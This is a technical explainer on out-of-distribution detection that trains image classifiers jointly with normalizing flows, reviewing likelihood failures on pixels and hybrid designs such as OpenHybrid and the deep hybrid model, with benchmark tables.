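# Jointly training a classifier and a normalizing flow for out-of-distribution detection

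## Classifiers, out-of-distribution inputs and normalizing flows

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs from a source or class that a model's training data do not cover. Inputs of the kind that the data do cover are called in-distribution (ID). For example, an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will eventually receive a picture of an eleventh, and a system that flags the picture can pass it to a person instead of acting on a wrong label. One family of detectors pairs the classifier with a density model, which estimates how common similar inputs were in training. The density model here is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that computes exact probability densities. Researchers can train the flow together with the classifier or fit it afterwards.

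### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the logit f_k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing e^(f_k) by its sum over all classes. These probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, and there is no output for "none of these". A high softmax probability therefore means that one known class has a larger logit than the others, but it doesn't indicate whether the input fits any of them.

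Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a photograph of an airplane. The network was trained only to find features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane shares some of those features with cats, the network outputs "cat" with high confidence. A detector that treats low confidence as a sign of an out-of-distribution input will also wrongly flag many ordinary ImageNet photographs, because they show several objects and a good classifier spreads its probability over several labels.

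Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a classifier built from ReLU units (units that output the larger of zero and their input) approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on each. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes linearly in α with its own slope. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others then grows without limit, which drives the softmax confidence to 1. With two logits 2α and α, for example, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Dividing the logits by a constant "temperature", a common way to soften a classifier's confidence, delays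 this but does not prevent it.

However, the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because it needs an unbounded input space and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The cat-dog argument is stronger for images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers one partial fix by adding an extra class whose probability provably dominates those of the original classes far from the training data. The guarantee holds only far from that data, and a photograph of an unfamiliar animal can be quite close to it.

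### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

An OOD detector therefore has to output a numerical score for each input as well as a label, and the score should be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Inputs that score below a threshold count as OOD. Since OOD examples are usually not available in advance, the threshold comes from ID data and is commonly set so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass. The share of OOD inputs that also pass at this threshold is the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR@95). Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 above 60% for scores computed from the logits, so most OOD inputs passed.

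To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 5, 3 and 2, and two OOD inputs score 4 and 1. The ID input scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 0.5 is chance level, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank OOD inputs *above* ID inputs. Schlumbom (2024) notes in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models* that the AUROC ignores how rare OOD inputs are. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still raise mostly false alarms when nearly all inputs are ID.

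The difficulty of OOD detection depends heavily on the OOD data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs barely resemble them. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the usual near-OOD test is CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from a hundred other classes. The usual far-OOD test is SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

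### Exact densities from a change of variables

A natural candidate for the score is the density of the input under the training distribution. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 proposal by Christopher Bishop: fit a density model to the training inputs, and refuse to predict wherever the density is low. A normalizing flow makes this possible for complicated data by learning an invertible map f from the input x to a vector z = f(x) of the same dimension, such that the z's follow a simple distribution, normally a standard Gaussian. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

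log p(x) = log p(z) + log|det J|

Here J is the Jacobian of f, the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks volume around x. The second term, the log-determinant, is needed because a region and its image under f must have the same probability. In one dimension, a small interval of width δx has probability p(x)δx, its image has probability p(z)δz, and setting the two equal gives p(x) = p(z)·|δz/δx|.

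Suppose the training data have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and let z = (x − 10)/2. The standard Gaussian has log p(z) = −0.92 − z²/2, and the derivative of z is 1/2 everywhere, so the log-determinant is log(1/2) = −0.69. At x = 10, z is 0 and the log density is −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.61. At x = 16, z is 3 and the log density is −0.92 − 4.5 − 0.69 = −6.11. The density is about 90 times higher at x = 10 than at x = 16, and a threshold of −4 on the log density would accept x = 10 and flag x = 16.

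Training maximises the average log density of the training data. The first term grows when f moves every z towards the origin, while the second grows when f spreads the z's out. Without the second term, f could trivially maximise the objective by shrinking all inputs towards the origin. For example, the map z = (x − 10)/1000 sends every plausible x almost exactly to the peak of the Gaussian, where log p(z) ≈ −0.92. But its log-determinant is −6.91, so the log density at x = 10 is −7.83, far below the −1.61 given by the original map.

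In high dimensions, the determinant takes the most computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the matrix is 3,072 × 3,072, and the work of computing the determinant of a general n × n matrix grows as n³. Flow designs are largely different ways to reduce this work.

Coupling flows, including the widely used RealNVP and Glow, split the input into two parts. Each layer copies one part unchanged and feeds it to a neural network, which outputs a shift t and a log-scale s for the other part. The layer then adds t to that other part and multiplies the result by e^s. The layer is easy to invert because s and t can be recomputed from the copied part. Its Jacobian is triangular, so the exact log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s, which takes very little compute. A single layer has limited expressiveness because it leaves part of its input unchanged and only shifts and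 scales the rest, so a useful flow stacks many layers and changes the split between them.

Residual flows keep the form of an ordinary residual network, in which each block computes x′ = x + g(x). Such a block is invertible if g is a contraction, that is, if g shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor L < 1. Designers enforce this with spectral normalization, a rescaling of each layer's weights that caps their estimated largest singular value. Inversion then works by repeated substitution, and after k steps the error has fallen at least in proportion to L^k. Every dimension can interact with every other in a single block, and Schlumbom reports that residual flows often match or beat coupling flows with fewer parameters. They pay in the log-determinant, which has no closed form here and becomes an infinite series:

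log det(I + J_g) = tr(J_g) − tr(J_g²)/2 + tr(J_g³)/3 − …

Random vectors give estimates of the traces with little computation. Cutting the series off after a fixed number of terms biases the result, so later versions stop at a random term and reweight the terms they computed, which makes the estimate unbiased but noisy. In principle a residual flow has an exact density, but these methods only estimate it.

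### What goes wrong on pixels

The obvious detector fits a flow to the training images and uses log p(x) as the score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that the flow assigned higher density to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the result in bits per dimension, the negative log density in bits divided by the number of values in the image, where lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images scored 3.464, while SVHN images, which show house numbers, scored 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the flow gave a typical SVHN image a density some 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Other generative models, variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, behaved the same way. Stopping the training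 early did not help.

The AUROC values are equally odd. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report 0.060 for RealNVP and 0.055 for Glow when the flows are trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is the OOD data. Flipping the sign of the score would not fix this in general, because flows trained on SVHN already rank CIFAR-10 correctly, with AUROCs of 0.984 and 0.991.

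Kirichenko and colleagues trace the failure to what coupling layers learn. A large scale s raises the log-determinant, but it also makes z large unless the shift t has first cancelled most of the value being scaled. A layer therefore assigns high likelihood when it can predict the pixels it transforms from the pixels it copies. This is easy in photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and it works on nearly any structured image, whatever it depicts. House numbers are even easier to predict because they have large smooth patches. When the researchers visualised the layers of a flow trained only on pictures of clothing, they found that the layers predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as well. Adding a narrow bottleneck to the networks that compute s and t, so that they could no longer copy local detail, made the flow correctly assign higher likelihood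 to clothing than to digits, but it only narrowed the gap between faces and house numbers.

The same flows had enough capacity to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and did so cleanly once the loss explicitly pushed down the density of SVHN images. But this did not carry over to other OOD datasets. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from face photographs still gave SVHN images about the same density as CIFAR-10 images.

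The pixel-correlation account fits coupling flows well, but it is probably not the whole story. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, varied the complexity of images systematically and found that simpler images received higher likelihood in five flow architectures, two of them residual designs without coupling layers. A more general argument, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take over from earlier work, splits the average gap in log density between ID data P and OOD data Q under a model M:

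E_P[log M] − E_Q[log M] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H is entropy, roughly how varied and unpredictable the data are. Even if the model fits P perfectly, so that KL(P‖M) is zero, the gap can be negative when the OOD data have much lower entropy than the training data, as smooth house-number images do compared with CIFAR-10 photographs. On this account, a better flow is not necessarily a better detector, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results. They trained RealNVP models of several sizes on faces, and the models with higher likelihood on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

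*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that continuous flows, which transform the data gradually instead of in discrete layers, still trail dedicated discriminative detectors for the same reason. To fix this, Kim and Yoon add noise to each test image before the flow scores it, using more noise when the image is less similar to the stored training examples. This corrects the ranking on their ten dataset pairs. The method works about as well when the flow receives only the noise, so the flow contributes very little information about what the image shows. That information comes from the similarity measure, which uses features from a separate pretrained network.

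### Moving the flow to features

If meaning separates ID from OOD images, the flow should perhaps work on a representation that already encodes meaning, such as the one inside a classifier. The classifier's encoder, which is everything before the last layer, maps the image to a feature vector h, and the last layer predicts the label from h. The flow can model the density of h instead of that of the pixels.

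Kirichenko and colleagues tested a version of this with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they fitted RealNVP to the encoder's 1,792-dimensional features of CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73 against SVHN and was above 0.99 against face photographs. The lower dimension alone can hardly explain the change, since 1,792 is more than half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. However, 0.73 is modest for a far-OOD test, and the encoder had learned from far more varied images than CIFAR-10 contains.

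An encoder trained only on the task's own classes may keep less of the information that distinguishes them from other inputs, and no density model can recover what the encoder has discarded. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and a standard detector based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

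So it matters what shapes the features, and here the designer has to choose. A post-hoc method fits the flow to finished features: the encoder's weights stay fixed, and the flow takes h as it finds it. *Learning What's Real* (2026), for instance, ranks unusual galaxies by fitting a flow to features that another network has already learned. Classification accuracy cannot suffer, but neither can the flow ask for information that the encoder dropped. Joint training, the route of the deep hybrid models that Schlumbom studied, instead minimises

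classification loss + λ · (−log p(h))

where the density weight λ sets how much the flow's loss counts, and both terms update the encoder. The density loss can then change the features themselves, for better or worse, while the flow is still learning to model them.

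## Putting the classifier on top of an invertible network

*Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) introduced the earliest design, in which the flow serves as the encoder. An invertible network f maps an image x to a vector z of the same dimension, and a simple classifier predicts the label from z. Because every layer up to z is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image, p(x), and not just the density of some features.

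### A linear classifier on a flow

The group used Glow as f and put a generalized linear model on top, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of z and passes it through a fixed function. For classification there is one weighted sum per class and the function is the softmax, so this part is the same as the last layer of an ordinary classifier. The log density of an image together with its label is

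log p(y, x) = log p(y | z) + log p(z) + log|det J|, with z = f(x)

where the last two terms add up to log p(x). One forward pass yields all three terms. With coupling layers, the extra work for the density grows only as D·L for D input values and L layers, according to the review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019). Every weight in f affects both the predicted label and the density, and only the weights of the linear layer belong to the classifier alone.

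The density term is far larger than the label term. At 2.40 bits per dimension, which one of the group's models reached on SVHN, an image with 3,072 values has a negative log density of about 5,100 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The same model's classification loss was about 0.25 nats per image. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore maximise

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

and choose the density weight λ in units of 1/D. With λ = 1/D, the weighted density loss in this example falls to 1.7 nats. A low weight also restrains the log-determinant, which grows when f stretches space and so makes z more sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Many older regularisation methods penalise exactly this sensitivity, so the group interprets a low λ as a regulariser in its own right.

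At test time, the model rejects low-density inputs. The proposed threshold is the lowest density of any training image, minus an optional margin. For a rejected input, the model outputs the label frequencies of the training data instead of the classifier's prediction.

The group trained one set of models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and another on SVHN. For the SVHN models, CIFAR-10 served as the OOD data:

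| Density weight λ | Error on SVHN | Bits per dimension, SVHN | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 | Entropy of predictions on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 15.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 7.06 | 1.15 |
| 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 | 6.16 | 1.68 |
| 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 7.03 | 2.14 |

Without the density term, the two datasets get nearly the same density. Even a small weight on that term separates them, but it raises the error by 0.6 percentage points. On MNIST, the error rose with the weight λ, from 0.67% at λ = 0 to 0.73% at 0.01/D, 2.22% at 1/D and 4.01% at 10/D. Going from 1/D to 10/D almost doubled the error and improved the density of the digits by only 0.01 bits per dimension. Images of letters from NotMNIST were already well separated from the digits at the smallest nonzero weight, with 5.84 bits per dimension against 1.83 for the digits.

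The last column of the table is less encouraging. If the model rejected every CIFAR-10 image, the entropy of its predictions would be close to that of the label frequencies, which is at most ln 10 = 2.30. The entropy was 2.30 on NotMNIST at every positive weight, but only 1.15 on CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.1/D, so the model probably accepted a large share of the CIFAR-10 images. The threshold may be the cause, since a single odd training image can lower it.

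The choice of datasets also favoured the method. Plain flows trained on SVHN already rank CIFAR-10 correctly, as Kirichenko and colleagues found, but plain flows trained on CIFAR-10 fail on SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues do not report results for this second case or any AUROC values, and they acknowledge that their rejection rule is not guaranteed to work.

### Where the weighted objective came from

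Weighting a generative term against a discriminative one predates deep flows by more than a decade. In 2004, Raina and colleagues trained some of the parameters of a naive Bayes model, a simple generative classifier, with an additional predictive objective. In 2006, McCallum and colleagues extended this to all of a model's parameters, with the objective α log p(y|x) + β log p(x).

Also in 2006, Lasserre and colleagues objected that such a weighted sum may not correspond to any single probabilistic model. They proposed giving each term its own parameters and linking the two sets through a prior. A flat prior gives two independent models, a prior that forces the parameters to be equal gives one generative model, and other priors give models between these extremes.

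Both schemes require the two parts to have parameters of the same kind, which is awkward for neural networks with different architectures. *Deep Hybrid Models* (Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017) instead lets the two parts share a latent vector z. In one version, a variational autoencoder models the image through z, and a convolutional classifier reads both z and the image. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Cao and Zhang's flow-based deep hybrid model is a different model, despite the similar name.

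In their tests, the generative term improved the classifier. The error on MNIST fell from about 0.8% to between 0.5% and 0.6%, and accuracy on SVHN rose from 92.12% to 92.73%. Changing the weight on the classification loss from 1 to 100,000 made little difference. The training error also fell more slowly than the plain classifier's, which suggests that the generative term reduced overfitting.

In the flow model, by contrast, accuracy fell with each increase in λ. A likely reason is that the classifier on a flow receives only z, whereas Kuleshov and Ermon's classifier also received the image and could ignore anything in z that didn't help it. However, the flow gives the exact value of log p(x), while a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound.

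### One Gaussian cluster per class

A flow can also classify images without a separate classifier if it maps each class y to its own Gaussian, centred at μ_y, instead of mapping all images to one Gaussian. The flow then gives a density p(x|y) for each class, and Bayes' rule turns these into class probabilities. The obvious training method, maximising log p(x|y) for the correct class, works very badly. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) reports that it gives an error of 61.75% on CIFAR-10 and 97.92% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 99%.

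The reason is again the difference in scale. Up to a constant, log p(x|y) equals log p(x) + log p(y|x). The plain objective weights both terms equally, and the density term is so much larger that label errors hardly affect the loss. The loss pulls each image towards its own cluster but does not push it away from the others, so the clusters drift together until the flow models all images as a single cluster.

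Ardizzone and colleagues derive a better loss from the information bottleneck, an older training principle that asks for a representation with little information about the input and much information about the label:

L = I(X, Z) − β · I(Y, Z)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the trade-off. The principle seems to rule out flows. An invertible network loses nothing, so I(X, Z) is infinite. The group's solution is to add Gaussian noise to the image with a standard deviation of 0.001, less than the step between neighbouring pixel values. The first term is then finite, and the network can reduce it by amplifying the noise relative to the image. When the noise is small, this term equals the usual negative log density of the noisy image plus a constant. The second term becomes the log probability of the correct class, and the whole loss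 is

−log p(x) − β log p(y | x)

Dividing by β gives the objective of Nalisnick and colleagues with λ = 1/β. The plain objective that failed is the case β = 1. Ardizzone's group states its results in terms of γ = β/D, so γ = 1 corresponds to λ = 1/D. The two models differ mainly in their last step. When the Gaussian clusters are spherical with equal variance, Bayes' rule produces a softmax over linear functions of z, so the second model also has a linear classifier, but the cluster centres fix its weights.

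They tested the models trained on CIFAR-10 against four OOD datasets: CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours, the same images with added noise, coloured line drawings of the same kinds of object, and ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The score flags both unusually high and unusually low densities.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error | Bits per dimension | Mean AUROC, four OOD sets | AUROC, ImageNet |
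|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density only (γ = 0) | – | 4.80 | 0.745 | 0.558 |
| Plain class likelihood (β = 1) | 61.75% | 4.81 | 0.739 | 0.558 |
| Both terms (γ = 1) | 10.27% | 5.25 | 0.688 | 0.546 |
| Classification only (γ → ∞) | 8.72% | 17.27 | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Ordinary residual network | 6.51% | – | – | – |

With γ = 1, the classifier works and the density model keeps most of its quality. The classifier's confidence is also much better calibrated than the ordinary network's, meaning that it more closely matches how often the predictions are correct.

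However, the labels did not clearly improve OOD detection. The mean AUROC fell as the classification term gained weight, although some datasets did not follow this trend. Adding the classification term at γ = 1 raised the AUROC for rotated colours from 0.707 to 0.788 but lowered it for noisy images from 0.911 to 0.772. The ImageNet photographs are the most relevant test because they resemble CIFAR-10 in pixel statistics but differ in content. The AUROC for these photographs stayed near 0.55 regardless of the weight.

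The best weight also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, models with γ = 1 already behaved almost like pure classifiers, because the harder task has a larger classification loss. The group preferred γ = 0.1. That model had an error of 42.57%, compared with 29.27% for the ordinary network, and a mean AUROC of 0.683.

### HYBOOD

In *HYBOOD*, Lee, Ahn and Choe (2025) keep Glow as the invertible network and change only the classifier. They average each channel of Glow's output over all image positions and pass the averages to a small classifier, which reduces the classifier's parameters from 15,360 to 240. The averaging happens outside the flow, so the form of the density doesn't change. They set λ heuristically, to 0.75 for MNIST and 0.30 for CIFAR-10.

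The smaller classifier performs almost as well as a linear layer applied to the whole output, but both have low accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974 on MNIST and 0.678 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.977 and 0.693 for the linear layer. The CIFAR-10 score is close to the 67.6% accuracy that *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) lists for a Glow hybrid, compared with 95.8% for a standard wide residual network. Ardizzone's flow models do much better, so the low scores are not an inherent limit of invertible networks.

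Lee and colleagues used images of new classes and corrupted images of the training classes as unfamiliar inputs. For the new classes, histograms of log p(x) clearly separated pictures of clothing from digits with the MNIST model, but only partly separated SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images with the CIFAR-10 model. The main paper gives no AUROC for either comparison.

Digits corrupted with fog, impulse noise (randomly placed extreme pixels) or stripes lay even further from the ordinary digits than the clothing did. A density threshold that rejects the clothing would therefore also reject most of these digits, even when the classifier could still identify them. Lee's group uses this sensitivity to rank corruptions by difficulty. The ranking combines a measure of image complexity with two comparisons between the flow's outputs for training and corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version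 of CIFAR-10, impulse noise ranked first, and the classifier generally did worst on the corruptions at the top of the ranking.

### What the exact density costs

The design's main strength is its exact joint density p(x, y) over images and labels. Summing over the labels leaves p(x), so unlabelled images can still train the flow. With 1,000 labelled MNIST digits, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the error from 6.61% to 0.99% by adding the remaining digits without labels, although two further regularisers contributed. The density can also reveal a gradual change in the data. In a regression task on flight delays, with eight attributes per flight, the flow gave later flights visibly lower densities than the flights it had trained on.

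An invertible network must keep the dimension fixed. An ordinary image classifier lowers the resolution layer by layer and ends with a short feature vector, but a flow that receives 3,072 values must also output 3,072. It can lower the resolution only by moving pixels into additional channels. The first layers have just three colour channels, which limits what a coupling layer can compute. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore placed only 8 coupling blocks at full resolution and 25 at each of the two lower resolutions.

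The layers are restricted too. A coupling flow has to mix the channels between its layers, for example with a fixed random rotation as in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020). *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) compares coupling layers with invertible residual blocks on the same weighted objective. The residual blocks were much better at both density modelling and classification. Coupling layers modelled the density poorly at λ = 1/D and classified worse at λ = 1, which suggests that they are not flexible enough to do both well at once.

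Ardizzone's results give a rough idea of how much each constraint reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, replacing an ordinary residual network with an invertible one raised the error from 6.51% to about 9%, even when training used only the classification loss. Adding the density loss raised it to 10.27%, so the architecture reduced accuracy more than the density loss did. Invertible classifiers have come close to standard accuracy even on ImageNet, but those classifiers did not have to compute a density.

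The last drawback matters most for OOD detection. An invertible network cannot discard anything, so z retains every pixel detail, and the density depends on all of it, including detail irrelevant to the class. Joint training does not remove this dependence. Given enough data and a flexible enough flow, the model can maximize log p(x) and log p(y|x) at once, for any positive λ, by matching the true density of the training images and the true label probabilities. The labels then have no influence on the learned density. With a real, limited flow they have some influence, but the AUROC of about 0.55 on ImageNet photographs suggests that it does little to make the density reflect what an image shows. Removing the dependence on irrelevant pixel detail requires an encoder that can discard information, and such an encoder no longer gives an exact density for the image.

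## Sharing one encoder between a classifier and a flow

An ordinary image classifier contains an encoder that can discard information and often outputs a feature vector h of only a few hundred numbers. A designer can keep this encoder and feed h to both the usual linear layer, which predicts the label, and a normalizing flow, which models the density of h. Only the flow has to be invertible, and it works in hundreds of dimensions instead of thousands.

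### What each loss term updates

For one labelled image, the loss is

−log p(y | h) − λ log p(h), with h = encoder(x)

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the second is the weighted density loss. The linear layer's weights appear only in the first term and the flow's weights only in the second, so each part learns from its own loss. The encoder's weights appear in both terms.

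The two losses meet at h. Gradient descent tries to move the features of an image in the direction

Σ_k (1[k = y] − p_k) w_k + λ ∇ log p(h)

where w_k is the linear layer's weight vector for class k, p_k is the predicted probability of that class, and 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, cat and dog, and a probability of 0.7 for the correct answer "cat", the sum is 0.3·(w_cat − w_dog). It pushes h towards the cat side of the decision boundary. The other part pushes h towards wherever the flow currently assigns a higher density. Backpropagation then turns the combined push into changes of the encoder's weights. If a designer blocks the flow's gradient at h, the encoder learns from the labels alone, as it does in a post-hoc method.

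### OpenHybrid

In *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenHybrid, in which a classifier and a flow share one encoder. In open-set recognition, a model must assign each test image either to one of k known classes or to an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Most earlier methods trained a classifier and then looked for outliers in its features, but Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that these features may lack the information that distinguishes unknown classes. They also argue that the features in Nalisnick and colleagues' classifier-on-a-flow design, which come from the flow, may separate the classes poorly. They therefore have the classifier and the density estimator learn the features together.

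The argument for joint training is incomplete because neither loss term directly rewards the encoder for keeping information about unfamiliar inputs. The density term rewards features that the flow can model well, but those features may not contain that information. The evidence for joint training therefore has to come from the experiments.

OpenHybrid's encoder comes from earlier open-set work and outputs 512 features. Its flow is a residual flow with ten blocks of three linear layers each, with 256 hidden units in the first six blocks and 128 in the last four. A learned shift and scale normalise the values before and after every block. OpenHybrid expresses the flow's loss in bits, divides it by the number of features and sets λ to 1. In nats, that corresponds to a weight of 1/(512 · ln 2), or about 0.003, on −log p(h), which is close to the 1/D that Nalisnick and colleagues used.

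The group writes the loss as a single sum but minimizes its two terms with separate optimizers, alternating between them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) minimizes the classification loss with a learning rate of 0.1, or 0.01 for the largest dataset. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, minimizes the density loss with a learning rate of 0.0001 and updates both the encoder and the flow.

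λ probably matters less under this scheme. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying the density loss by a constant hardly changes Adam's steps. The balance between the two losses then depends mostly on the two learning rates. That would fit the group's MNIST results, where weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave AUROCs of 0.993, 0.995 and 0.998.

At test time, OpenHybrid rejects an image if log p(h) falls below the threshold

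τ = (lowest log p(h) of any training image) + s

and otherwise outputs the most probable known class. The group computes the minimum on training images without augmentation and sets s to 80 for all datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues had *subtracted* their margin from the minimum. Adding one means that the model also rejects the least typical training images, which stops a single odd image from dragging the threshold down. The group chose the value 80 empirically and does not explain how.

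The main tests report the AUROC. The group either split a single dataset at random into known and unknown classes, five times per dataset, or took the unknown classes from CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet contains small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. C2AE, which uses class-conditioned autoencoders, was the strongest earlier method on every benchmark except MNIST. The group reimplemented the classifier on a flow.

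| Benchmark | Known / unknown classes | Softmax confidence | C2AE | Classifier on a flow | OpenHybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 / 4 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.643 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | 6 / 4 | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.559 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.677 | 0.895 | 0.583 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 4 / 10 | 0.816 | 0.955 | 0.590 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 4 / 50 | 0.805 | 0.937 | 0.594 | 0.955 |
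| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 0.577 | 0.748 | 0.520 | 0.793 |

The flow on features does far better than the flow on pixels (last two columns). The known and unknown images in these tests have similar pixel statistics, so a flow on pixels has little information to separate them, and its AUROC is near chance in every test except MNIST. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes are known, the flow on features also ranks SVHN correctly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC is 0.951 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.856 with the datasets' roles reversed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the encoder maps the many clusters of natural images into a space that better suits a flow with a single Gaussian base, but say they cannot prove it.

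The flow's size mattered little. With 4, 8, 10 and 16 blocks, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.945, 0.948, 0.950 and 0.958.

None of these comparisons isolates joint training, since a flow on a finished classifier's features would also avoid the pixels. The group tested that separately. They trained the encoder and the classifier, froze both, and then fitted the flow. The F-score over the known and unknown classes was lower in all three tests:

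| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Joint training | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.865 |

This F-score comparison is the paper's most direct evidence for joint training, but it is weaker than it looks because the F-score, unlike the AUROC, depends on the threshold, and both versions used s = 80. Log densities of features from two differently trained encoders can have different scales, so a margin that suits one may reject too many or too few images for the other. The MNIST histograms do show a cleaner separation after joint training, which suggests that the threshold does not fully explain the difference there. The researchers report no AUROC for the frozen encoder. They also claim that outlier detection does not affect the classification of known classes, but they do not report the accuracy of the same network without the flow.

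### The deep hybrid model

In *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao and Zhang (2022) adopted this arrangement and criticised OpenHybrid on two points. One is that it applies the two losses' gradients to the weights separately instead of jointly. This correctly describes OpenHybrid's alternating updates, but its Adam step for the flow also changes the encoder, so both losses shape the features in both models.

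It is less clear whether simultaneous updates help. Cao and Zhang also trained a version of their model without spectral normalization, which resembles OpenHybrid but uses simultaneous updates. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.951 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and 0.998 with SVHN, the same as OpenHybrid. Trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it had an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.856 for OpenHybrid. However, the two models also have different encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simultaneous updates.

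Cao and Zhang also object that OpenHybrid mistakenly uses p(h) as if it were p(x). The OpenHybrid paper does write p(x) for the flow's output, but it states that this is an abuse of notation and that the density is over the features. To justify the substitution, Cao and Zhang bound the encoder's weights. They argue that this makes the encoder roughly preserve volumes, and so makes p(h) roughly equal to p(x).

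They also suggest that labels should help because whether a picture is unfamiliar depends on what the classes are. In their toy example, the same two test pictures count as ID if the training labels name digits and as OOD if the labels name colours. A density model trained without labels has no information about which difference matters. In the deep hybrid model, the flow never receives a label, but it works on features shaped partly by the labels.

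The method adds a flow on the features of an ordinary residual classifier and bounds the classifier's weights. For images, the classifier is Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 28 convolutional layers, ten times as many channels as a basic residual network of this type, and 36.5 million weights. The flow uses OpenHybrid's design with wider hidden layers.

The bound comes from spectral normalization. After each gradient step, the training procedure estimates the largest singular value η of every weight matrix W in the encoder, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. It then replaces

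W by (c/η)·W if η > c

and leaves W unchanged otherwise. Cao and Zhang use c = 6 for the image models. A layer with η = 9 therefore has all its weights multiplied by 2/3, and a layer with η = 4 keeps its weights. The estimate comes from power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W and its transpose so that the vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. One iteration per training step has to suffice, because an exact computation at every step would take too long. The flow's own layers keep the stricter bound below 1 that every residual flow needs.

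### One image through training

During training, the procedure pads each CIFAR-10 image by four pixels on each side, takes a random 32 × 32 crop, and may flip it horizontally. The first convolution expands the three colour channels to 16. Three groups of four residual blocks follow, with outputs of size 32 × 32 × 160, 16 × 16 × 320, and 8 × 8 × 640. The network then applies normalisation and a ReLU, and averages each of the 640 channels over its 64 positions. If the flow receives the same features as the linear layer, the resulting 640-dimensional vector is h.

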